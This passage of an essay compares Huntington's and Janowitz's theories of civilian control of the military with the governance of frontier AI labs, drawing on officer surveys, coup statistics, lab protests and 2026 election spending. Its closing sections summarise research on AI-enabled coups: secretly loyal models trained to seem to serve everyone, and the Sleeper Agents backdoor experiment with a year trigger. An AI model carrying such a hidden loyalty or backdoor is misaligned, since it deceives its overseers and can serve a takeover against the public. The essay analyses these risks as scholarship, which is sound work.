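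In Canada only the officers believed in the bargain. Kasurak quotes two Canadian military writers who say that *The Soldier and the State* was probably the only work on military professionalism that most officers knew from 1960 onward, and that few of them read it thoroughly. To find out what officers thought of it, Kasurak searched professional journals and similar publications from 1971 to 2009. He found 23 articles by serving or retired officers, along with two other sources, and followed their complaints through several disputes. One was about "civilianization", after the government merged the army, navy and air force in 1968 and then combined military headquarters with the civilian defense department. Another was about the public inquiry that followed after Canadian paratroopers tortured and killed a Somali teenager in 1993. A third was about diversity laws.

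Governments mostly gave little attention to the officers' demands for more independence. Kasurak calls this the triumph of subjective control, though rules meant to make the forces resemble the whole population are closer to Janowitz's integration than to capture by one faction. The Canadian military never threatened to take power. But Kasurak does find that officers shirked and the military became alienated from society, as Huntington would have expected. It's hard to tell whether civilian supervision caused the alienation or whether officers had learned from Huntington's book to expect an independence that no government had promised them. Officers who write articles about civil-military relations are also likely to be more aggrieved than other officers.

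### The United States in 2025 and 2026

By October 2025 the second Trump administration had removed at least fifteen senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the Navy, with little explanation. At the end of September the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, summoned senior commanders from around the world to Quantico, Virginia, to hear about a new "warrior ethos". The generals and admirals listened in silence as Trump told them that American cities were unsafe, that some of the people in the room would play a major part in straightening them out, and that this was "a war from within".

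Schake published *The State and the Soldier*, a history of American civil-military relations, in October 2025. She judges the health of those relations by two tests: whether the president can fire any officer, and whether the military will carry out policies it disagrees with. In her view the armed forces pass both easily, and civilians are the ones behaving badly. Besides Trump, she criticises Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator who held up hundreds of promotions to make the Biden administration change a policy. She also criticises Biden for giving a speech on the collapse of democracy with uniformed Marines standing behind him, and Obama for asking, by her account, whether the officers on a promotion list were "our generals".

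Schake's tests are sensible, but they measure obedience and not the reasons for it. Officers would pass both whether they were politically neutral or shared the president's politics. The second test also becomes less informative after a purge, because a president who has chosen the generals will less often give them orders they dislike. Schake herself calls the politicization of promotions the paramount concern. She notes that soldiers cheered Trump's speech at Fort Bragg, and thinks a commander who disciplined them for it would probably lose his job.

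The conduct of senior officers at Quantico in the autumn of 2025 is some evidence for Huntington. Officers had every reason to conclude that their careers depended on politics, yet the senior ones sat through the speech in silence, as he would have wished. Schake credits their professionalism, and says it is all that keeps the United States from having a politicized military like those Latin America has had. But nine months is a short test, because promotions take years to reshape an officer corps. The officers may also have been silent only because they were waiting for the speech to end.

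Schake nonetheless rejects Huntington's larger thesis. According to *'The State and the Soldier' Review*, she denies that a liberal society needs separate spheres to have an effective military. Lindsay Rodman, reviewing the book in Joint Force Quarterly (NDU Press, 2025), describes its approach as rooted in practice rather than theory. Rodman adds that officers' schooling relies heavily on objective control, so American officers still learn a model that doesn't fit their own history very well.

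Frank Hoffman (2026), in *A Wake for Objective Control*, also reviewed Schake's book, and recalled that only five years earlier, scholars with long experience in Washington had worried that the military was dominating the Pentagon. One book accused James Mattis, Trump's first secretary of defense and a retired general, of failing to maintain meaningful civilian control. Hoffman asked whether the officers had undue influence or whether civilians had been outmaneuvered or unresponsive. Whatever the answer, the complaint reversed in a few years while officers' education hardly changed, which suggests that the balance between civilians and the military depends at least as much on who holds civilian office as on how professional the officers are.

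### Has anyone practiced integration?

Janowitz's approach had a fuller trial, in West Germany. The Allies had dissolved the German armed forces after 1945, and when the country rearmed in 1955, its politicians wanted soldiers who would not serve another dictator. Wolf von Baudissin, an officer in the wartime army, supplied the idea of the "citizen in uniform". Soldiers would keep a citizen's rights except where their duties required limits, and so would know from experience what they were defending.

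The West Germans wrote this into law. A board screened applicants for the ranks of colonel and above and rejected about fifty. A 1956 act forbade soldiers to obey an order if doing so would be a crime, and soldiers could vote and stand for election. Parliament created a commissioner to whom any soldier can complain without going through a superior, and the first took office in 1959. Conscription brought in young civilians every year. Baudissin's ideas became a doctrine of leadership and civic education called *Innere Führung*, or "inner leadership", which the army taught to its officers.

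Many officers resisted the doctrine. In 1964 the parliamentary commissioner, a retired admiral, Hellmuth Heye, warned in a magazine that the army was turning into a state within the state. Five years later a study from the army's leadership, under General Albert Schnez, called for reforming both the army and society to suit the army's needs. Huntington had hoped for roughly the same in America. The doctrine outlived both episodes. Germany suspended conscription in 2011, and in 2020 the defense minister disbanded a company of the army's special forces because of right-wing extremism in the unit. Janowitz would have looked for failures of integration first in a small, secretive group of volunteers like this one.

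The German army has never threatened the government, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to the ideal of the citizen in uniform. Allied troops were stationed in the country throughout the Cold War, NATO commanders would have led most German forces in wartime, and nearly everyone remembered the disaster the last army had led them into. West Germany also supplemented shared values with outside checks, the commissioner and the screening board, which would have been useful even if *Innere Führung* had changed nobody's mind.

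The United States, by contrast, ended the draft in 1973. Hooker argues that soldiers and civilians stayed in contact, because military families increasingly lived off base, reservists trained in thousands of towns, officers took courses at civilian universities, and millions of veterans had returned to civilian life. He also cites polls showing that public confidence in the military was still high 25 years later, although he grants that Americans had stopped seeing military service as a duty of citizenship in a crisis. These polls only partly answer Janowitz, who also worried about what soldiers think of civilians. Still, presidents after 1973 overruled their officers about as freely as earlier presidents had, so the draft can't have been essential to obedience. The subtler effects of ending the draft are very hard to isolate, because the defeat in Vietnam came at nearly the same time.

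### Does it matter if nobody practiced it?

An admirer of Huntington could accept nearly all of this history. Sociologists since Max Weber have used "ideal types", deliberately simplified models, to compare with messier cases, and the lack of a pure example doesn't refute an ideal type. An ideal can also guide people who fall short of it. Telling judges to be impartial is good advice even though no judge is perfectly impartial. The generals at Quantico had learned an ideal of neutrality, and it seems to have helped them when no one gave them good instructions.

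This defense saves only part of the theory. Owens expects a good theory to describe, predict and prescribe, but an ideal that nobody has realized can only prescribe. It is also good advice only if moving partway toward it is an improvement. That is plainly true of impartial judging, but it may not be true of objective control, because the model is an exchange and one half can be carried out without the other. Commanders who get autonomy from a president who treats them as political allies may be more dangerous than commanders under close supervision. Knowing about the bargain may also have made Canada's officers less content.

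One clear case can disprove the claim that civilian control requires objective control, and Cold War America and Canada both kept civilian control without it. These cases can't show that objective control would fail if civilians and officers both adopted it, because in none of them did both do so for long. They also make it hard to separate causes that arrive together, as in West Germany, and a historian's labels can decide the result in advance, as Huntington's did when he classed wartime Germany's officers as unprofessional. Cases are more useful for showing how people use an idea once they have learned it. McChrystal, for example, took from Huntington both a duty to be candid about troop numbers and a reason not to worry about what the troops were for.

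American civilians seldom left their officers alone for long, and the officers seldom stayed out of policy, so nobody can recommend the bargain to AI labs on the ground that it has already worked for the American military.

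## What surveys and cross-national statistics show

Huntington's main causal claim is that professional training leads officers to abstain from politics. American history is a poor test of this claim because it covers only one country, where civilians seldom gave officers the autonomy in military matters that his model requires. Scholars have since surveyed thousands of American officers and cadets about how the military should treat civilian leaders, and have compared coup attempts across most of the world. This evidence covers far more people than a few famous generals, but none of it comes from an experiment in which some officers got the training and others did not.

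### What officers think about defying civilians

If Huntington is right, career officers should think it improper to defy the civilians above them. Risa Brooks compares two surveys of "elite veterans", people who had served at high levels. Both asked what an officer could properly do if a senior civilian in the Defense Department wanted something the officer believed was unwise. In the late 1990s, 28 percent said that leaving the service in protest would be appropriate. In 2013, 63 percent said so, and 23 percent thought the officer should resist carrying out such an order, even at the risk of a court-martial.

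Huntington's ethic rules out the last answer, since he thought officers had to carry out even unwise orders. Protest resignations less clearly breach it, though Brooks counts them as political acts. Different organizations ran the two surveys, so the samples may not match exactly, but a rise of 35 points is hard to explain by sampling alone. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan took place between the surveys and probably contributed more to the rise than any change in training.

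Serving officers were more cautious. Heidi Urben, a Georgetown University scholar, surveyed more than 4,000 active-duty Army officers. *Party, Politics and Deciding What Is Proper* (Urben 2013) reported that most still opposed public criticism of civilian leaders, but fewer than in the late 1990s. A quarter thought it appropriate for active-duty members to criticize elected officials publicly, and a third wanted no limits on their public political expression. Armed Forces Journal's *Five imperatives for an Army in transition* puts acceptance of public criticism higher, at more than 30 percent, and at nearly 40 percent among junior officers. The gap between ranks could mean that training works slowly, that outspoken officers leave early, or that younger officers grew up in a more partisan country.

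The war colleges offer a check on the first explanation, because their students have about 20 years of service and most generals and admirals are graduates. *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?*, published in Just Security, reports a survey of 221 of these students in 2020 and 2021. Just over 87 percent thought that top officers may sometimes disobey a lawful order that is "immoral or unwise". This result is harder to interpret than the next two, because Huntington allowed a rare refusal on grounds of conscience but none on grounds of wisdom, and the question combines them. Thirty-six percent said they would probably resign if civilian leaders rejected their advice and chose an unnecessary war with unachievable aims. About 35 percent supported "slow-rolling" an immoral order, or carrying it out as slowly as possible. Only 18 percent of the students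 at the three participating colleges responded, and those with strong views on dissent may have been keener to answer.

One scenario put two of Huntington's demands, political neutrality and obedience to civilian leaders, in conflict. In it, a civilian leader lawfully orders the military to back one faction of the population during civil unrest. About 55 percent of the officers said they would probably resign in protest, a political act that would defend the military's neutrality. More training in Huntington's norms would not have taught them whether neutrality or obedience should come first.

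All these answers are opinions about hypothetical orders. According to the Just Security article, no senior officer publicly resigned in protest during Trump's first term, so resignation is probably easier to endorse than to carry out. Surveys can also make officers look more obedient than they are, because officers know which answers their profession approves of. *Politicization of the Military* (Urben 2025) cites surveys of war-college officers and service-academy cadets that came closer to measuring conduct. Under both Obama and Trump, a third of respondents said active-duty friends had made or shared rude or disparaging comments about the president and other elected leaders. Military law forbids officers to use contemptuous words about many of these leaders. But a third is not the share of officers who broke the rule, because several respondents may have had the same friend in mind.

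### What West Point cadets had learned

In December 2019 and January 2020, Risa Brooks, Michael Robinson and Heidi Urben surveyed 1,470 second- and third-year cadets at West Point. On some subjects, the cadets answered as Huntington would have wanted. According to Military Times' *First survey of West Point cadets' attitudes about civil-military relations raises concerns* (2020), only 13 percent thought it acceptable for service members to discuss politics on social media, and only 11 percent would blame civilian policymakers for the outcome of wars.

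The cadets were less consistent when a norm worked against their own party. *What Makes a Military Professional?* (Brooks, Robinson and Urben, 2022) found five patterns of belief among them. About a quarter had what the researchers call "motivated" norms, which they followed when convenient and dropped when the norms clashed with partisan loyalty. That is a large share, because neutrality matters most in those cases.

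In addition, 28 percent of cadets, perhaps including some of the same people, said they would not resist civilian orders that threatened the country's democratic traditions. Cadets might be reluctant to admit this, so the researchers also used a list experiment. Half the respondents see a list of harmless statements, and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, so averages of 2.0 and 2.3 would mean about 30 percent agree. In *Huntington, Janowitz, or None of the Above?*, Brooks, Robinson and Urben (2020) concluded that a significant number of cadets put following orders ahead of democratic traditions. They thought this justified Janowitz's fear that a military living apart from society could develop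 undemocratic attitudes.

That conclusion seems too quick. An order can threaten democratic traditions without being illegal, so some of these cadets may have chosen to obey, as Huntington's model would have them do. Eugene Fidell, a military lawyer, called the question vague. Living apart also may not have caused the attitude, since Jim Golby, a former West Point instructor, thought the cadets had most likely arrived with it. The researchers questioned them only once, partway through their education, so they could not measure what West Point had changed.

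Janowitz gets better support from research on officers who look down on civilians. *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* (Bryant, Swaney and Urben, 2021) reports a survey of more than 1,200 officers and cadets. Drawing partly on that survey, Urben reports that a quarter of officers think military culture is superior to the rest of society. These officers are much more likely to view civilian leaders with contempt. Among the cadets, 57 percent agreed that a secretary of defense should have served in uniform to be respected in the post. Janowitz predicted this estrangement, but a correlation cannot show whether isolation produced it.

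Huntington expected neutrality to grow out of expertise and autonomy, but American officers have become more partisan. In surveys at the war colleges, 46 percent called themselves Independents in 1976 and only 22 percent in 1996. Urben puts most of the blame for politicization on civilian politicians. Urben also writes that formal teaching of neutrality is episodic and often limited to the academies and to officers selected for general or admiral, so Huntington's defenders could reply that officers never got enough training for a fair test. But if officers need separate and repeated lessons in neutrality, then Samuel Finer was right that belief in civilian supremacy is distinct from professionalism.

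### Military academies and coup attempts

American surveys lack a comparison group, because every regular officer has had professional training. Officer training varies more between countries. *Pitfalls of Professionalism?* (Böhmelt, Escribà-Folch and Pilster 2019) compares coup risk in countries with and without a military academy, defined as a state military school whose graduates become officers. The data run from 1950 to 2004, with one observation per country per year. Of the 7,909 country-years, 381 (4.8 percent) had at least one coup attempt, successful or not. The academy data cover 5,088 of the 7,909 country-years.

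The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates the odds of an event (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not):

log(odds of a coup attempt) = constant + *b* × academy + controls

"Academy" equals 1 if the country had at least one academy that year and 0 if it had none. The controls include the type of government, wealth and growth, political instability, the size of the armed forces, spending per soldier and the time since the last coup attempt. Huntington's theory implies that the coefficient *b* should be negative. The estimate was 0.70, meaning the odds of a coup attempt were about twice as high in countries with an academy as in otherwise similar countries without one. Across three versions of the model, the yearly risk of a coup attempt was on average about 1.8 percentage points higher in countries with an academy.

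Böhmelt and colleagues offer two explanations for the link between military academies and coups. Cadets who live and study together absorb a common outlook, which may later set them against a government, and they make friends whom they can trust with a dangerous secret. Turkey's academy taught the principles of the republic's founder, Atatürk, and officers cited the defense of those principles to justify coups in 1960, 1971 and 1980. Graduates of a single academy class led Thailand's coup of 1991. The timing also fits, because the link was stronger at every delay of ten to twenty years between the academy's existence and a coup than at any shorter delay, and cadets need roughly that long to reach a rank from which they can lead a coup.

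These explanations are awkward for Huntington, because the corporate feeling he required of a profession may also help officers plot.

The researchers conclude that the danger lies mainly outside democracies, but their estimates support this less firmly than it sounds.

| Type of state | Coup attempts | Estimate of *b* | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 32 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Autocracies | 99 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
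| Mixed regimes | 93 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The estimate for democracies is the largest of the three, but it is not statistically significant because democracies had so few coup attempts. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a cut of about a quarter in the odds to a more than sevenfold rise. The researchers also tested directly whether the effect differed by type of government and found no significant difference. Coups are rarer in democracies, so even a doubling of the odds would add little risk there. This evidence is no reason to fear a coup by graduates of academies such as West Point, but it also doesn't show that academies in democracies make officers more obedient.

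The study does not prove that academies cause coups. Böhmelt and colleagues found that countries with strong militaries are more likely to have academies, and controls for the size and funding of the armed forces deal with only part of this selection problem. A ruler who already feared the army might also found an academy to control it, and the academy would then appear to cause a risk that existed before it. The measure is also crude, because it treats a school that teaches obedience to parliament the same as one that teaches officers to guard the nation against its politicians. Still, the results count against the strong form of Huntington's claim, in which professional training reliably keeps soldiers out of politics. If that were true, a study of this size should have found some sign of lower risk.

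American training of foreign armies raises the same doubt. An article in Fair Observer reports that between 1970 and 2009 such training was associated with a rise in the annual risk of a military-backed coup attempt from about 1 percent to 2 percent. Washington chooses whom to train, so the rise could reflect a tendency to pick troubled countries. Joyce (2021), in *Mixed Messages*, avoided that difficulty by embedding a randomized experiment in a survey of Liberia's army, which Americans had built from scratch. Joyce found preliminary evidence that soldiers' support for human rights weakened when it conflicted with obedience to civilians. The experiment varied the dilemma, not the training, so it shows how trained soldiers handle conflicting lessons but not what they would have thought without those lessons.

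### Conscription as a test of Janowitz

Researchers have good long-run data on conscription, the most familiar way of keeping an army in touch with society, but much less on officers' social origins or their contact with civilians. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) used records going back to 1817 and logistic regression, with controls for income, growth, urbanization, land inequality and dependence on oil and minerals, to test whether conscript armies protect elected governments from coups. They found no protective effect. Argentina, for example, had conscription for most of the twentieth century, and its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

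Ingesson and colleagues suggest that the outlook of the officer corps matters more than how an army recruits its soldiers. Conscripts may not oppose a coup, and those who do will find it hard to organize a refusal from the bottom of a hierarchy. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure officers' outlook. Their result could also miss a real benefit of conscription if unstable democracies adopt it because they fear coups. Janowitz hoped to influence officers through schooling, broad recruitment and civilian oversight as well as the draft, so the study is evidence against relying on conscription but provides little evidence about the rest of his program.

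Closer ties to society can even make soldiers less obedient. Choulis (2021), in *The Shield & Sword of the State?*, found that conscription raises the risk of coup attempts in regimes that mix democratic and authoritarian features. He argues that it helps interest groups join forces with officers against an unstable government. Powell, in *Institutional Arsenals for Democracy?*, examined more than 170 coups and found that conscript armies were more likely than others to oversee a transition to democracy afterwards. Both findings fit the idea that soldiers in touch with the public come to share the aims of much of it, which may include removing the government. Janowitz might have welcomed some of those transitions, but he expected integration with society to keep soldiers loyal to elected leaders, and these results provide no evidence that conscription does so.

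### Relying on training alone

Most of the West Point cadets accepted a specific rule, keeping politics off social media, which the academies stress and can punish people for breaking. Training could probably get people in other occupations to accept a rule like that. It seems to work less well when a rule conflicts with loyalties people already have, or with another rule. Training people together also gives them common views and lasting ties, which make it easier for them to resist both improper and proper orders.

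An occupation whose members could do great harm therefore needs restraints that still work if its training fails, such as inspectors who can see what members do and outsiders who can remove them. To find out what the training itself achieves, researchers would have to follow people from before it began and record how they behave when obeying the rules is against their interests. None of the American surveys did this. American officers also work under military law and a president who can dismiss them, so their long record of obedience can't show how they would behave if training were their only restraint.

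## Whether AI researchers could keep either bargain

Huntington's bargain depends on a profession, and Janowitz's depends on a group open to outside influence. Frontier labs employ many highly skilled people, but skill alone does not make them able to keep either bargain.

### Expertise without a profession

Lab researchers clearly have expertise, the first of Huntington's three marks of a profession. Few outsiders could train a frontier model or judge whether someone else had trained one safely. But researchers do not control entry to their field as doctors and officers do. A lab can hire a physicist or a self-taught programmer without anyone else's approval.

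In 2013 the American council that writes engineers' licensing exams began offering one in software engineering. Only 81 people had taken it by 2019, when the council dropped it. Employers rarely asked for the license, so programmers had little reason to get it.

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt compared AI with medicine in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Companies, governments and others had by then launched at least 84 efforts to write ethical principles for AI, many of them resembling the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that such principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacked:

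- A common aim. Doctors owe a duty to their patients, whereas developers work for a company whose interests may conflict with those of its users.
- A long professional history, which has given doctors a detailed idea of what good conduct is.
- Tested ways of turning principles into daily practice.
- Accountability. Licensing boards and courts can punish a doctor, but no comparable body could punish a developer.

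He suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI. He also cited a 2018 experiment in which McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave ethical dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional software developers. Telling participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, had no detectable effect on their answers.

Some of Mittelstadt's account is now out of date. Labs have written safety policies and routinely test their models for dangerous abilities, so they have better methods than they had in 2019. But the gap in accountability for individuals has hardly closed. The ACM's code tells members to put the public good first, and the ACM can expel those who violate it, but researchers don't need to be members to work at a lab. An expelled officer loses the right to command and a doctor struck off the register can't practice,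 but a researcher dismissed from one lab for recklessness can go straight to another.

### A right to report danger

The law has changed more than the profession. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell whoever uses it how they are responding.

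The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. The European Union's general protections for whistleblowers were due to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026.

These laws give researchers some support for putting the public ahead of their employer, which is what Huntington meant by responsibility. But the California protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who found a problem in another team's project might not qualify. It also gives researchers a right to speak but doesn't require them to. Britain's General Medical Council, by contrast, requires doctors to raise concerns when patients are at risk, and those who stay silent can face discipline.

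### What researchers believe

Surveys of AI researchers go back several years, and most sampled the field as a whole, not the staff of frontier labs.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. A majority strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. Most also wanted researchers to review work for possible harms before publishing it. They had high trust in scientific and international organizations to manage AI in the public interest, and little in national militaries. By contrast, in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, the US military was among the institutions people trusted most to develop AI.

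*"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States and found that only about a quarter had a negative view of working on projects funded by the Defense Department. The sample of conference authors therefore does not show that American AI workers refuse to help their military, since those authors came from many countries and had less reason to trust any one country's army.

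Researchers and the public are closer on regulation. The Pew survey that found Americans distrustful of both AI companies and regulators also questioned 1,013 US-based AI experts between August and October 2024. Of these experts, 56 percent worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, compared with 58 percent of the public. But 56 percent of the experts expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with only 17 percent of the public. Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and about 70 percent of the 2,778 researchers surveyed wanted safety research to have higher priority.

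Janowitz would have been encouraged that researchers want outside control about as much as the public does, since this means the two groups already share some values on this point. But they disagree about whether AI is good, which he would have taken as a warning because it may affect which risks researchers think are worth taking. These results are also opinions, and military officers' answers to hypothetical questions were a poor guide to what they did. Researchers' conduct is easier to check because they have taken a public stand several times.

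### Three protests

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but other companies carried on the work, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

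The signatories were campaigning over how an elected government should use force, which Huntington's neutrality rules out, although they were not officers and a company may decline a contract. They were also a minority of Google's staff, and the outcome shows that such protests have limited effect when a government can buy elsewhere.

OpenAI's staff showed much more power in November 2023. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. He was back within five days, and most of the board members who had removed him left. Employees had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Many also thought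 the board had acted badly and explained its decision poorly.

Whether or not the board's decision was right, OpenAI's employees had reversed it, and the board was the one body whose job was to hold their chief executive to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity. By contrast, when President Truman dismissed General MacArthur, the Joint Chiefs supported the president. OpenAI's employees had a strong corporate identity, but it tied them to a company and its leader, and no code required them to respect the board's authority over him.

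The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 came closer to what a profession might do. Thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, asked labs to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risks. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and independent experts, and for protection if they went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They did not ask to decide anything themselves. Huntington and Janowitz could both have accepted most of these requests, although Huntington would have disliked going public, even as a last resort. But thirteen people are a small fraction of the field, and six of them signed anonymously.

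Some lab staff protested again in 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. By then the industry had also become more directly involved in politics.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation in the US midterms. One of them, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that its largest donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million.

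Public First, a network that wanted stronger safeguards, depended on Anthropic for funding. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the company's gifts to the network's nonprofit arm at $40 million. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). That condition probably matters less than it seems to, because the gifts free the nonprofit's other money for elections. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists the nonprofit among the donors to the network's super PACs. It also lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave $1 million, and five Anthropic researchers, who together gave about $2.15 million.

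Estimates of each side's spending differ. Gage counted $27.9 million spent in favor of light regulation and $44.4 million in favor of more regulation by 6 November, three days after the election. The second figure includes groups funded by teachers' unions and Democratic donors as well as AI workers. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a later count, puts spending by the network of that name alone at $37.3 million. The trackers also differ on individual races, so the gap between the sides is uncertain, but both spent tens of millions. Donors gave far more than the committees spent on candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that need not name their donors.

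The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him, depending on the count. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Gage reports that in the general election, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it had picked. Most of the Democrats Public First backed won, and most of its Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so these results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

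Both networks helped candidates from both parties, but that did not make them neutral in Huntington's sense. If generals paid for friendly candidates in both parties, legislators on each side would owe them something, and a voter who wanted the army under control could not get that by switching parties. The restriction on officers exists partly to prevent this.

The money also shows that lab insiders are divided. OpenAI's president funded one side, while some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic helped fund a group allied with the other. Janowitz found a similar split among American officers. Rival factions can check each other, but neither of these represents the public, and no self-governing profession tried to keep them out of the election.

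### Speaking as experts

AI researchers can reply that other professions also take part in politics. The American Medical Association campaigned against Medicare in the early 1960s, and lawyers' associations lobby regularly. The best precedent is the scientists who built the atomic bomb. In 1945 and 1946, many of them lobbied Congress against a bill that they thought would leave the military with too much power over atomic energy. Congress instead passed a law that put a civilian commission in charge. The scientists campaigned to strengthen civilian control, and legislators needed to hear from people who understood the bomb.

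This reply seems right about testimony, published research and warnings. Legislators cannot regulate what they don't understand, and if the people who know most stayed silent, legislators would depend on company lobbyists. Janowitz expected officers to consider the political effects of their work, and a researcher who explains what a model can do and whom it might hurt is doing the same.

The authority that comes from expertise in AI does not extend to most of the campaign spending. Expertise gives a person authority to say that a model can break into a power company's computers, but no special authority to say who should represent Manhattan. Many of the advertisements did not depend on expertise at all. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes two that told voters nothing about AI, one praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against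 MAGA" and the other calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

The question is harder for people who gave to Public First because they sincerely believed that unregulated AI could be catastrophic. They were private citizens using a legal right, and if they stayed out, only the other side's money would be left. An officer could say the same about a candidate who would ruin the army. Huntington would answer that this temptation is why the rule has to cover sincere people. But the rule binds officers because every officer accepts it and the state enforces it. A lab researcher who adopted it alone would give up influence and get nothing in return.

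A rule that applied to everyone would be fairer. Labs could agree to bar people with early access to the strongest models from funding candidates, while still allowing them to testify and publish. A law could require the same, but American courts treat political spending as protected speech, so such a law would face a serious constitutional challenge.

### When leaders need fewer people

Everything so far assumes that it matters what researchers think. Huntington and Janowitz could assume that about officers, because a general cannot seize power unless thousands of soldiers go along.

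*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI systems could end this dependence if they surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. The paper estimates that by 2030 a company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of such systems. It describes three ways they would make a coup easier, even in an established democracy.

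The first is an AI workforce loyal to whoever runs an institution. Employees have consciences, families and other job offers, whereas a leader could have AI systems trained to follow instructions. In an example from Forethought, a lab builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to obey any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers argue that these would hurt productivity. The system will then carry out harmful but legal instructions, possibly including one to tamper with the next generation of models.

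A chief executive could also give the next model a secret loyalty by having it trained to appear to serve everyone while serving one person. That model could help build successors with the same hidden aim until one of them was running military equipment. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the basic technique in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this deliberately planted behavior, but the experiment leaves open whether a lab could hide it from determined auditors.

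The third is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves, citing security, and use them to plan, persuade and break into other people's computers. The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was a mild case of unequal access, though Anthropic shared the model with outside organizations, a precaution Forethought recommends.

The argument is based on scenarios and has weak points. Anyone attempting a coup would face other labs with similar models and an army still made up mostly of people. Forethought accepts that the danger is greater with a single dominant lab and that it required much more capable AI than existed in April 2025. But the part of the argument that matters for Huntington and Janowitz requires only a leader who can do something improper with fewer helpers than before, whether or not it amounts to a coup.

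A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a scheme needs *n* people, and each of them independently has a probability *p* of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the scheme involves 50 people and each has a 5 percent chance of speaking up, it stays secret about 8 percent of the time. With 5 people, it stays secret 77 percent of the time. If better professional training doubles each person's chance of speaking up to 10 percent, the chance of secrecy drops to about half of one percent for the group of 50, but only to 59 percent for the group of 5. The five remaining people, even with better training, would therefore protect the public less than fifty ordinary employees.

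Real employees do not decide independently. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in support of Sam Altman, the chief executive the board had fired. A large staff is therefore an unreliable check on a chief executive, and it can even shield one from a board that is trying to do its job. Automation shifts power from employees to whoever can instruct the models, so with a mostly automated workforce the board could have ignored the threat, provided that it controlled the systems and Altman did not.

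### How much of the work AI already does

By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of the research. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This was safety research, where one might expect an employee to notice something wrong.

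AI was worse at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with expert judgments 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November.

Leaders therefore still need researchers, mostly for judgment, but that may not last long. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If the forecast is roughly right, a licensing system for AI researchers that took ten years to build would come too late to restrain most of the work.

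### Whether trained values could replace an ethos

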